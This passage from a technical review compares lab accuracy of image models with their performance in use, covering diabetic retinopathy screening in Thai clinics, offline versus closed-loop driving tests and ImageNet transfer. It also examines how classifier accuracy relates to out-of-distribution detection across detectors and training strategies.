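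These tests did contain a harmful reversal, yet specialised methods still gained little over ordinary training. The argument that popular benchmarks are misspecified because they lack such shifts therefore can't fully explain these methods' disappointing record.

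## Lab scores compared with results in clinics, vehicles and the field

A test on slides from a new hospital is still a lab test, because the images are fixed and nobody acts on the model's answers. To find out whether lab scores predict performance in use, researchers have to compare them with results from working clinics and moving vehicles. Screening for diabetic eye disease offers some of the most direct comparisons. Researchers have scored one Google model in the lab, tested it in a trial on new patients and studied the nurses who used it.

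### A retinal model in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses there photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist elsewhere, who can take up to ten weeks to reply, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google's model grades the photographs and can in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

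The lab score comes from *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019). The study tested the model on photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 of Thailand's health regions, a different population from the one in its training images. The model flagged 96.8% of cases with disease serious enough to refer (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 95.6% of cases without it (its specificity). The screening programme's own graders had a sensitivity of 73.4% and a specificity of 98.0%.

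Both sets of figures are probably too high. A panel of specialists reviewed the images on which the model and the human grader disagreed, but only 5% of those on which they agreed, so a diseased image that both had missed usually counted as healthy. Suppose the model flags 97 of 100 known diseased images, but it and the grader both missed 13 others. The model's true sensitivity is then 97 out of 113, or 86%. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used the 5% sample to estimate this effect, and corrected the model's sensitivity to 86.2% and its specificity to 93.4%. The graders' sensitivity fell to 61.1%, still below the model's.

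The test also left out 4,595 of the 29,943 images, about 15%, because the model, the grader or both had judged them too poor to grade. A clinic can't leave out patients whose images are poor. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the model, and found that its demands on image quality conflicted with the conditions there. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the MIT Technology Review article reports that the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs. Each image also had to be uploaded for processing, which slow internet connections delayed, and one nurse said they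 had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

The lab score covers only gradable images, so none of this contradicts it, but rejected images can greatly change what a screening programme achieves. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, with a model that has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity on gradable images. In the second and third columns of the table, the model rejects the images of one in five patients with the disease and one in five without it, and the clinic refers everyone whose images were rejected to a specialist.

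| | No photographs rejected | One in five rejected, all referred patients attend | One in five rejected, half of those patients attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients referred | 140 | 312 | 312 |
| Healthy patients referred | 45 | 216 | 216 |
| Diseased patients whom a specialist sees | 95 | 96 | 86 |

The rejections more than double the specialists' work and lower the specificity of the whole process from 95% to 76%. If everyone attends, the programme misses hardly any disease. If half of the patients with rejected photographs can't attend, it misses 14 cases instead of five, although the model's accuracy on usable photographs is the same in all three columns.

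Changing the clinics' procedure could reduce this problem without altering the model. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that her team amended the study's rules so that eye specialists first reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records and referred only patients who needed it. Making the model accept more images would have been riskier, because when the model and a human grader disagreed in the lab study about whether an image was gradable, specialists sided with the model 71% of the time.

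The share of unusable photographs also depends on who takes them, so a clinic can't predict it from a model's lab score. MDedge, a medical news service, reported on a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer.

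The Google model's accuracy held up fairly well in use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at nine primary care sites. The paper has the same lead author as the lab study, though the two spell the name differently. The model graded each patient's photographs on the spot, and retinal specialists reviewed every image as a safety check. The trial measured how well the model detected sight-threatening disease. The closest lab figures are for severe retinopathy or macular oedema, a swelling in the central part of the retina.

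| | Lab study | Trial in clinics (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,517 | 7,651 |
| Sensitivity | 93.6% | 91.4% (87.1–95.0) |
| Specificity | 98.2% | 95.4% (94.1–96.7) |

The difference in sensitivity is small enough to be due to chance. The drop in specificity means that the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged more than doubled, from 1.8% to 4.6%. A different threshold can't explain why sensitivity and specificity both fell, since it would have raised one and lowered the other. The photographs or patients in the clinics may have been harder to assess, or the incomplete review may have made the lab figures too high. The specialists who checked the images had about the same specificity as the model but a lower sensitivity, 84.8%.

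Beede mentions that her team visited the clinics alongside a study of the system's performance there, probably this trial. If so, the same deployment produced both a good accuracy result and the complaints about rejected images and slow connections. The lab score predicted well how the model would grade a usable photograph, but it did not predict the extra trips, retakes and waiting.

### Seven commercial systems on the same patients

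The Thai results concern one model, so they can't show whether differences between models in the lab persist in use. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) compared seven commercial systems for detecting diabetic retinopathy. They ran every system on the same 311,604 images, whatever their quality. The images came from 23,724 American veterans screened in the Seattle or Atlanta area between 2006 and 2018. According to the University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently*, the systems came from Eyenuk, Retina-AI Health, Airdoc, Retmarker and OphtAI.

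*The Path to Validating AI Screening Systems* (Lu, Rajesh and colleagues) reports a sensitivity of 51% to 86% and a specificity of 60% to 84%. Among 100 patients with disease that needed referral, the least sensitive system would miss 49 and the most sensitive would miss 14. HealthDay News (2021) reports that most of the systems did no better than the human graders when measured against images that experts had regraded. According to HCPLive, one system was less sensitive than the humans to proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage of the disease. HCPLive also quotes Lee as calling the inconsistency alarming because some clinics already use these products.

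Poor photographs may have lowered every system's scores, but they can't fully explain the 35-point range in sensitivity, because all seven systems analysed the same photographs. The systems must have differed in how well they recognised disease, how well they handled bad images, or where their makers had set the threshold for referral. Which cause applies matters to a buyer, because a clinic can adjust a threshold using data from its own patients, whereas a system that can't distinguish diseased from healthy eyes needs retraining or replacement.

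A rough calculation can help separate a change in threshold from a loss of ability. Suppose a model's scores for healthy and diseased patients follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(\text{sensitivity}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{specificity})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit used earlier for accuracy. Moving the threshold raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount, so $d$ changes only if the model becomes better or worse at telling the two groups apart.

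*The Clinical Influence after Implementation of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Software*, a study of another retinal system, cites a device that had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in its original report. Later, in primary care, its sensitivity was 79.4% and its specificity 93.8%. The first pair gives $d = 1.14 + 1.32 = 2.46$ and the second gives $d = 0.82 + 1.54 = 2.36$. If the bell curves are a fair description, these values correspond to AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.95. The device separated healthy from diseased eyes almost as well as before, and a stricter threshold would account for nearly all of the fall in sensitivity. A camera that lowers every patient's score by the same amount would have the same effect, even if nobody changed the threshold.

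Both results came from use in clinics, although *The Clinical Influence* presents them as a case of good lab performance that declined in practice. The original figures match those that *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* gives for the main trial of IDx-DR, the first AI device that American regulators cleared to detect the disease on its own. That trial had 900 participants at ten primary care sites. Results from a trial in clinics may not apply to clinics unlike those that took part.

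*The Clinical Influence* also mentions a model whose specificity was 91.6% on its main test set but ranged from 73.3% to 92.2% on ten datasets from different ethnic groups. At 73.3%, the model wrongly flags about 27% of healthy patients, compared with about 8% on the main test set. Because the false alarm rate could match the lab result at one clinic and triple at another, an average drop in specificity would be of little use to a particular clinic.

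### How few medical studies leave the lab

Retinal screening has unusually many results from outside the developers' own test sets. The review *Radiology artificial intelligence* covers 535 studies from 2015 to 2019 that applied deep learning to medical scans. Of these, 98% used existing records, and only 77, or 14%, tested the model on data from elsewhere (external validation). The median study had 460 patients. If 50 of them had the disease and the model found 45, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 79% to 96%, too wide to reveal a moderate drop at a new hospital.

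External validation was also uncommon in cancer imaging. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reviews 35 studies, of which 11 included external validation and two used data gathered prospectively from new patients. Eight excluded low-quality images, and the other 27 reported nothing about image quality. The studies therefore don't show how often a hospital would get unusable images, which were the main difficulty in the Thai clinics, or how the models would handle them.

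*Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, another review, warns that many studies may overestimate accuracy because they tested the model only on data from its original source. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) still describe doubts about performance at other hospitals as a major barrier to clinical use.

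External validation is usually still a lab test on stored images. Even *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review of practical results, includes several studies that tested models on a dataset. Most trials in clinics measure how accurately the model detects disease. According to the Croatian review, few trials of retinal screening measure patient outcomes. The others can't show whether better detection prevents vision loss.

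### Driving: when errors change what the model sees next

Unlike a model that grades patients' photographs, a model that steers a car affects the next image it receives, so its mistakes can build on each other. Developers often test driving models offline, comparing the model's steering with an expert driver's in each frame of a recording, without letting the model control the car. In a closed-loop test, the model controls the car and has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

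Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well the first kind of test predicts the second. They trained 45 models to predict a steering angle from a camera image, varying the training data, the network's depth and the training method. They tested each model at up to 11 stages of its training, using CARLA, a driving simulator with two towns. All the training data came from the first town, and the main test took place in the second, in weather absent from that data. Each test consisted of 25 trips among traffic and pedestrians, scored by the share completed.

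The usual offline score, the mean squared difference between the model's steering and the expert's, predicted success poorly. Its correlation with the share of completed trips was 0.39 in absolute value, so it accounted for about 15% of the variation in that share. The table shows how much other recordings and other error measures improved the correlation.

| Recordings | Offline error measure | Size of correlation with trips completed |
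|---|---|---|
| Front camera, normal expert driving | Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| Front camera, expert's steering sometimes disturbed | Mean squared error | 0.54 |
| Front camera and two side cameras | Mean squared error | 0.77 |
| Front camera, normal expert driving | Mean absolute error | 0.61 |
| Front camera, normal expert driving | Share of frames with an error large relative to the expert's steering | 0.64 |
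| Front camera, normal expert driving | Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |

These correlations exclude the half of the results with the worst offline scores, because Codevilla and colleagues wanted to compare models that were at least fairly good. The narrower range of scores probably weakened the correlations, but developers choosing a model to deploy would also rule out those that did badly offline.

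Better recordings may help because they test the model on images like those its own errors will produce. An expert stays in the lane, so recordings of normal driving contain few examples of a car drifting off the road. A model may copy the expert perfectly in these frames and still be unable to recover from a small mistake. Side cameras show the road at an angle, much as it would appear from a car that has turned slightly off course, and disturbing the expert's steering forces the expert to make real recoveries.

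Averaging over frames also hides how errors add up. Suppose two cars travel at 35 km/h, each pointing one degree off the right direction in every frame. One car's error switches between left and right, so it wobbles but stays in its lane. The other's error is always to the left, so after ten seconds it is 1.7 metres off course. Their errors have the same average size. Codevilla and colleagues therefore expected a measure that adds up errors over several frames to predict success better. It did not, so the lack of recovery examples is the better-supported explanation.

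Of two models with similar prediction errors, one crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. The first model's steering was badly wrong for a moment during a turn, which hardly affected its average error over a long recording.

Because the relation was weak, choosing the model with the lowest mean squared error worked little better than choosing at random. Codevilla and colleagues made 12 comparisons, each between two to four versions of a model that differed in one respect, such as the amount of training data. The version with the lowest squared error drove best in six of them, and random choice would have succeeded in four or five. The version that scored best on the measure based on relative error drove best in ten, but the researchers had already seen that this measure did well on these models,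 so it might do worse on new ones. Many of the comparisons were close. In one, the version with the lowest squared error completed 76% of its trips in the first town and the version with the highest squared error completed 92%, a difference of four trips out of 25.

All the driving took place in a simulator. Codevilla and colleagues think the weak correlation probably carries over to real roads but are less sure of the details. Their only real-world data were recordings, on which they compared three existing models offline. Overall accuracy ranged from 78% to 83% and accuracy in turns from 32% to 51%, so reporting only the overall figure would have hidden the largest difference between the models.

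### Datasets gathered for real use

Many developers start from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and train it further on their own images, so ImageNet accuracy is often the first lab score they consult. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether it predicts performance on six image collections that experts gathered for practical purposes. They took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, trained them further on each collection, and tuned each network carefully.

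Across all 19 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on the new tasks, but this trend came largely from the oldest and weakest networks. It almost disappeared among networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives the results for this group. The slope is the number of points, on a scale of 100, gained on the new task for each extra point on ImageNet.

| Task | Score used | Correlation | Slope |
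|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal in a camera-trap photograph | Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Grade diabetic retinopathy | Agreement with clinicians | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Identify proteins in microscope images | Macro F1 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Detect melanoma, a skin cancer | AUROC | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diagnose disease in cassava leaves | Accuracy | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Classify land use in satellite images | Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.00 |

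Networks that score ten points higher on ImageNet tend to score about three points higher on the protein task and one point higher on the camera traps, but half a point or less on the other four tasks. The correlation is strongest for melanoma, but even there, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do only very slightly better. The melanoma trend was stronger when Fang and colleagues scored the networks by accuracy instead of AUROC, so whether progress on ImageNet appears to transfer can depend on the metric.

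A flat line could mean that a task is too easy to show differences. This is probably true of the satellite images, where every network with more than 60% ImageNet accuracy scored over 98.5%. Retinopathy scores had room to improve, but choosing a network with higher ImageNet accuracy did not improve them. The best entry in a public competition reached 0.936 on the agreement score, on which 1 is perfect. Fang and colleagues raised the scores of their own networks by at least 0.03 with larger images, extra training photographs and more random alterations of those photographs. After these changes, an older and smaller network scored 0.896 and a deeper one of the same type scored 0.890.

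Earlier work had found that ImageNet accuracy did predict success on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues found that the images in all 12, like ImageNet's, came from the web. They repeated the earlier experiment on one of the 12, CIFAR-10, with their own training procedure and again found a strong correlation. The training procedure therefore doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ, and neither does the number of classes or training images. Fang and colleagues suspect that web photographs share features that microscope slides and camera-trap images lack. A statistical measure of distance between image collections supports this, though they call the measure only a rough indicator.

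These findings are compatible with accuracy on the line, which applies to models that keep the same classes and receive no further training. Here each network was trained on new images for a new task, and what it had learned from ImageNet mattered less. A hospital that plans to train a model on its own slides should therefore give little weight to small differences in ImageNet accuracy among modern networks.

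Results on other practical datasets were a better guide. Fang and colleagues found that, for every task except satellite images, a network's average score on the other five tasks helped predict its performance even after controlling for ImageNet accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues found something similar for shifted images.

All six tasks have practical purposes, but they are still lab tests. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, and the camera-trap photographs came from the same locations. The study compared performance on ImageNet with performance on realistic datasets, but did not measure performance in a clinic or in the field.

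### Too few models with both kinds of score

To measure how well lab scores predict performance in use, researchers would need to score many models on the same lab images and in the same clinics or on the same roads. None of the studies above does this. The Thai work has both scores, but for only one model. Fang and colleagues tested many networks but have no results from use, and Codevilla and colleagues tested many models that drove only in a simulator. Lee and colleagues tested seven systems on the same patients, but the makers' own figures come from different patients, cameras and thresholds.

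Seven systems would be too few even if they had all taken the same lab test. If their lab scores had a correlation of 0.7 with their results in use, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.95, which includes both no relation and an almost perfect one. With 21 systems, it would run from about 0.4 to 0.9. *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues, 2024) tested that many on 156 patients photographed with a handheld camera, but with so few patients, chance would obscure differences between similar algorithms. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues) evaluated several systems in England's national screening programme, which can supply far more patients. Adding a shared lab test to such a study would come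 closest to showing whether lab scores predict performance in use.

Without such data, nobody can say how much performance in use changes with each point of lab accuracy, or how large a drop a typical clinic should expect. The available cases don't give a representative average, because developers seldom deploy models with poor lab scores. Some of the rejected models might have done well in a clinic, just as some driving models with high prediction errors drove well in the simulator.

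## Accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar images

A hospital can't tell from a classifier's test accuracy whether the classifier can flag slides of tumour type C, which is not among its labels. Testing this requires slides of unfamiliar types, which may be rare. If more accurate classifiers were also better at OOD detection, the hospital could choose a model by accuracy and skip the extra test. Several large comparisons suggest that they are, but a study that changed only the training strategy found almost no relation between accuracy and OOD detection among the more accurate models.

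### How detectors score an image

Most of these studies use post-hoc detectors, which compute a familiarity score from a trained classifier without retraining it. Some detectors need only the classifier's outputs. The simplest takes the highest softmax probability. Another, the energy score, combines the logits without turning them into probabilities:

$$s(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Unlike softmax, the energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, so adding 10 to every logit adds 10 to the score.

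Other detectors use features, the numbers that a network computes from an image before it produces the logits. KNN (k-nearest neighbours) measures the distance between an image's features and those of the closest training images. GRAM uses features from layers throughout the network. The features from a layer can be written as a matrix $F$ with one row for each feature and one column for each position in the image. Its Gram matrix, $FF^\top$, records how strongly each pair of features occurs together. GRAM compares these values with the range found among training images of each class and rates an image as less familiar when they fall outside that range.

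An example shows how the scores can disagree. Suppose the tumour classifier computes only two features per slide. The first is the logit for healthy tissue, the second is the logit for type A, and the logit for type B is always zero. The nearest training slides have features (3.2, 1.0) and (2.0, 2.3).

| New slide | Features | Highest softmax | Energy | Distance to nearest training slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
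| Healthy tissue | (3.0, 1.0) | 0.84 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Borderline between healthy and type A | (2.0, 2.0) | 0.47 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Type C, unlike any training slide | (7.0, 2.0) | 0.99 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| Type C, resembling healthy tissue | (3.1, 1.1) | 0.85 | 3.3 | 0.1 |

Softmax and energy both rate the third slide as the most familiar of the four, because its features are an exaggerated version of those of healthy tissue, but KNN would flag it. Softmax would flag the borderline slide first, although the training data included similar slides. None of the three scores can detect the last slide, because its features nearly match those of healthy tissue.

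### How accuracy enters the AUROC

Detection depends on accuracy partly because a softmax detector relies on the classifier's confidence. A classifier is usually less confident when it is wrong, so the detector tends to confuse misclassified familiar images with unfamiliar ones. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) measures this by computing one AUROC for the familiar images that the model classified correctly and another for those it got wrong.

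Let $a$ be the test accuracy, $A_c$ the AUROC for correctly classified familiar images against unfamiliar ones, and $A_w$ the AUROC for misclassified familiar images against unfamiliar ones. A randomly drawn familiar image belongs to the first group with probability $a$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_c + (1-a)\,A_w$$

This is exact for any one model and set of test images. If $A_c$ is higher than $A_w$ and neither changes, the overall AUROC rises with accuracy even though the detector does no better on either kind of image.

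The table illustrates the size of this effect with figures from *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026). AUROCs are on a scale of 100. The first two columns are averages over 56 models, and the last two are calculated from them with the formula, so they are not any one model's results.

| Detector | Correct against unfamiliar | Misclassified against unfamiliar | Overall at 76.19% accuracy | Overall at 80% accuracy |
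|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax | 90.72 | 67.70 | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

For softmax, about four extra points of accuracy add 0.9 points to the AUROC, which would be 79.2 at 50% accuracy and 88.4 at 90%. A study that compares weak and strong classifiers using softmax should therefore find a positive correlation between accuracy and AUROC, even if the strong ones are no better at recognising new classes. For GRAM, the same calculation gives no correlation.

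The gap between the two groups can be useful. Softmax distinguishes a model's correct predictions from its mistakes with an AUROC of 84.75, while GRAM does no better than guessing, at 50.03. Flagging a familiar slide that the classifier got wrong is useful if a pathologist reviews every flagged slide, but it is a false alarm if the hospital is using the flags to look for new tumour types.

### Comparisons that found a positive link

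Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting new classes. They trained small networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used other classes as the unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10, for example, they trained on six classes and held out the other four. Across several datasets and three methods, the correlation between accuracy and detection AUROC was 0.95. Differences between the datasets probably explain some of this correlation, since handwritten digits are easier than small photographs both to classify and to tell apart from new classes.

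Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet comparison doesn't have this problem, because all the models learned the same classes. They tested networks of several designs on two sets of 1,000 unfamiliar classes, a hard set similar in meaning to the ImageNet classes and an easy set of dissimilar ones. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy set. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00, respectively. A vision transformer didn't fit the trend, but its pre-training had included some of the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

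They also raised accuracy by training longer, using stronger augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and making other changes. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, detection improved as accuracy rose. With these changes and the largest logit as the familiarity score, a standard classifier beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than a correlation among existing models, because the researchers changed the training and saw both metrics improve.

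Vaze and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect better classifiers to be less confident about new classes. With unlimited data, a network that minimises the usual training loss is perfectly calibrated, so they expect better classifiers to have more trustworthy confidence. Extending this to new classes is doubtful, because calibration concerns only familiar images. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on healthy tissue and tumour types A and B but still be very confident about type C.

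The largest comparison of this kind covers 525 ImageNet classifiers. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, took unfamiliar classes from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that contains the standard 1,000 classes. They removed classes that overlapped with the familiar ones, such as "bear", because ImageNet already has "brown bear". For each model they then did the following:

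1. They computed its average confidence on 150 images from each unfamiliar class.
2. They sorted the classes by this average and formed 11 levels of difficulty, each with 1,000 classes. The classes on which the model was most confident formed the hardest level.
3. They computed the AUROC at each level on 50 other images per class.

The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65, and it ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 at every level except the two hardest. But among the most accurate fifth of the models, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. In that group, a model's ability to give its own mistakes lower confidence correlated more strongly with OOD detection, at 0.54 to 0.77. Accuracy is therefore least informative when a developer is choosing among the most accurate models.

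Pre-training may have inflated the overall correlation. Some of the 525 models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, so their training data already included images of the "unfamiliar" classes. Galil and colleagues found that this pre-training improved detection, particularly at the easier levels. If it also raised accuracy, the two metrics would rise together, but prior exposure to those classes wouldn't help a model detect a tumour type absent from all its training data. The main results also use softmax confidence, so some of the correlation probably comes from the arithmetic above.

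### Training with wrong labels

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues studied a wider range of detectors and made classification harder by using wrong training labels. They trained 396 classifiers of three designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of clothing photographs. Some classifiers were trained on clean labels, and others on sets in which 9% to 40% of the labels were wrong. Some of the errors came from crowd workers or shopping websites, and the researchers generated the rest. They tested 20 detectors with each classifier on seven sets of unfamiliar images.

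Even a small share of wrong training labels harmed detection. On CIFAR-10, GRAM's AUROC fell from 94.5 with clean labels to 89.5 when crowd workers had mislabelled 9% of the images, and to 88.6 when they had mislabelled 40%. KNN's fell from 93.6 to 90.1 and 86.3 under the same conditions. A hospital that wants a classifier to flag unknown tumour types therefore has another reason to check its training labels.

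Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found that most detectors were poor at telling misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Krumpl and colleagues, who review this study, report that its strong correlation between accuracy and detection came almost entirely from the correctly classified images. As classifiers became more accurate, their correct predictions became easier to tell apart from unfamiliar images, but their remaining mistakes did not. So the correlation did not arise only because more accurate classifiers make fewer mistakes.

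### One network trained in 56 ways

The models compared above differed in several ways, including design, size and training data. A larger network may be better at both classifying images and detecting unfamiliar ones simply because it is larger. To isolate the effect of training strategy, Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks that had the same design (ResNet-50) and training images (ImageNet) but were each trained with a different strategy. The strategies included several kinds of augmentation, adversarial training (on images altered to cause mistakes), learning to compare images before learning labels, and recent recipes that combine many techniques for raising accuracy.

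They tested 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images. Two "near" sets contained classes similar to those of ImageNet, three "far" sets contained less similar classes, two "extreme" sets contained handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and one set contained synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failure.

Detection improved with accuracy only among networks no more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 (76.19%), where the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Most of the networks well below this accuracy were adversarially trained, so the improvement mainly reflects milder adversarial training. The correlation was −0.08 among networks at or above the standard accuracy and 0.04 across all 56 networks.

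A correlation of −0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks, which is too little to show that higher accuracy generally harms detection. Its p-value is far below 0.001 only because the calculation pools a very large number of results from different detectors and test sets. The result is better evidence that, above the standard accuracy, a network's accuracy predicts almost nothing about how well it detects unfamiliar images.

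Individual networks show how far the two metrics can diverge. The AUROCs in the table are averages over all detectors and test sets.

| Training strategy | Test accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 56.2% | 74.5 |
| AugMix (combines several alterations of one image) | 77.6% | 89.7 |
| MixUp (blends two images and their labels) | 77.6% | 84.1 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.6% | 79.7 |
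| timm A2 (a recent combined recipe) | 79.9% | 86.7 |
| TorchVision 2 (another combined recipe) | 80.9% | 74.3 |

The AugMix and MixUp networks had the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differed by more than five points. The TorchVision 2 network was the most accurate of the 56 networks, yet on average it detected unfamiliar images no better than one with 56% accuracy.

The decline among the most accurate networks must come from some change in the networks themselves, because the changing share of mistakes doesn't explain it. Krumpl and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for correctly classified and misclassified images, and both rose and then fell as accuracy increased. The two AUROCs had a rank correlation of 0.87 across networks and detectors.

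The choice of detector also matters, and its effect depends on the network it is used with. Krumpl and colleagues divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The category of unfamiliar images (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounted for 34%. The interaction between network and detector accounted for 21%, more than the network alone (10%) or the detector alone (7%). When the researchers left out the near sets, on which most detectors struggled, the interaction's share rose to about a third.

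No detector was best for every network. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations (the outputs of its internal units), had the best average rank, at 5.2 out of 21, but its performance varied a lot between networks. GRAM came second, with an average rank of 6.5, and was more consistent. Several detectors, including SCALE, performed at or near their best on the standard ResNet-50. Researchers often develop and test new detectors on that network, so published results may overstate how reliable these detectors are on networks trained differently.

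### Why strong augmentation hurts some detectors

Many detectors depend on familiar images producing larger logits or activations than unfamiliar ones. Some ways of raising accuracy reduce this difference. If MixUp blends 60% of a healthy slide with 40% of a type A slide, it trains the network to give the two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. CutMix pastes a region of one image into another and mixes the labels in a similar way. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. All three methods discourage very confident outputs in training.

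Krumpl and colleagues found corresponding changes inside the networks. Networks trained with MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 had smaller features than the standard network, and these features varied less from image to image. The change was greatest for TorchVision 2, which also produced more than a hundred times as many near-zero activations. The largest logits of familiar and unfamiliar images increasingly overlapped.

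The next table shows the effect on two detectors, measured as the share of unfamiliar images each one wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. The unfamiliar images come from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs.

| Detector | Standard training | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 31% | 58% | 71% | 78% |
| ReAct | 17% | 40% | 59% | 89% |

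ReAct caps unusually strong activations before computing the energy score. This works well for the standard network, in which unfamiliar images have lower average activations that vary more from unit to unit. This pattern is weaker in networks trained with the other strategies. ReAct is the better detector for the first three networks and the worse one for the last, so the choice of detector depends on the network. KNN and GRAM rely less on the size of the activations, and their performance fell less. Krumpl and colleagues recommend such detectors for networks trained with strong augmentation or similar methods.

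The type of augmentation may explain why these results differ from those of Vaze and colleagues, who improved detection partly with stronger augmentation. They used RandAugment, which alters one image at a time and keeps its label. In the ResNet-50 comparison, the network trained with RandAugment had an average AUROC of 88.8, almost the same as the 88.9 of a network trained without it. So augmentation that preserves the label may do little harm, while blending images and labels does more. This can't be the whole explanation, because Vaze and colleagues also used label smoothing, although on a much smaller network and with fewer classes.

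The two studies also suggest that accuracy is a much better guide to detection when a developer is choosing between small and large networks from one family than when choosing between training recipes. Vaze and colleagues found an almost perfect relation between accuracy and detection within the ResNet family, which gives some reason to expect the more accurate network in a family to be better at detecting unfamiliar images.

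The main limitation of the study by Krumpl and colleagues is its focus on one network design, the ResNet. They also checked four vision transformers, which were more accurate than the ResNets but not better at detection. Four models are too few to establish a trend. They also tested only one network per strategy, so some of the smaller differences in AUROC may come from the random seed instead of the strategy. Chance seems unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between AugMix and TorchVision 2.

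### Whether detection benchmarks test what a user needs

A high AUROC shows that a detector distinguished two particular sets of images, but the detector may not recognise the unfamiliar images a hospital receives. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that detectors based on a classifier measure something other than unfamiliarity. Softmax measures the classifier's uncertainty about which listed label to choose, and distance-based detectors measure whether an image has unusual features. Neither property is the same as belonging to a new class, as the borderline slide and the last type C slide in the earlier example show.

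One experiment used a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Telling these apart doesn't require the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, so the training did little to teach the network those features. When the unfamiliar images were dogs, a detector based on distance to the training features had an AUROC of 53.7, barely better than the 50 expected from guessing. A tumour classifier could fail in the same way if type C differs from healthy tissue only in details that don't help recognise types A and B.

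The paper also estimates how much of the error no detector could remove. The estimate uses a linear classifier trained to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones in four ImageNet networks. The classifier was given labelled examples of both, which a real detector never has, but it still couldn't fully separate the harder sets. The paper presents this as evidence that the features lacked some of the necessary information. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might have separated the images better, and a detector such as GRAM can also use information from earlier layers.

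Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector may not use the right ones. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. A detector adjusted to recognise tumour type C might therefore become worse at recognising type D.

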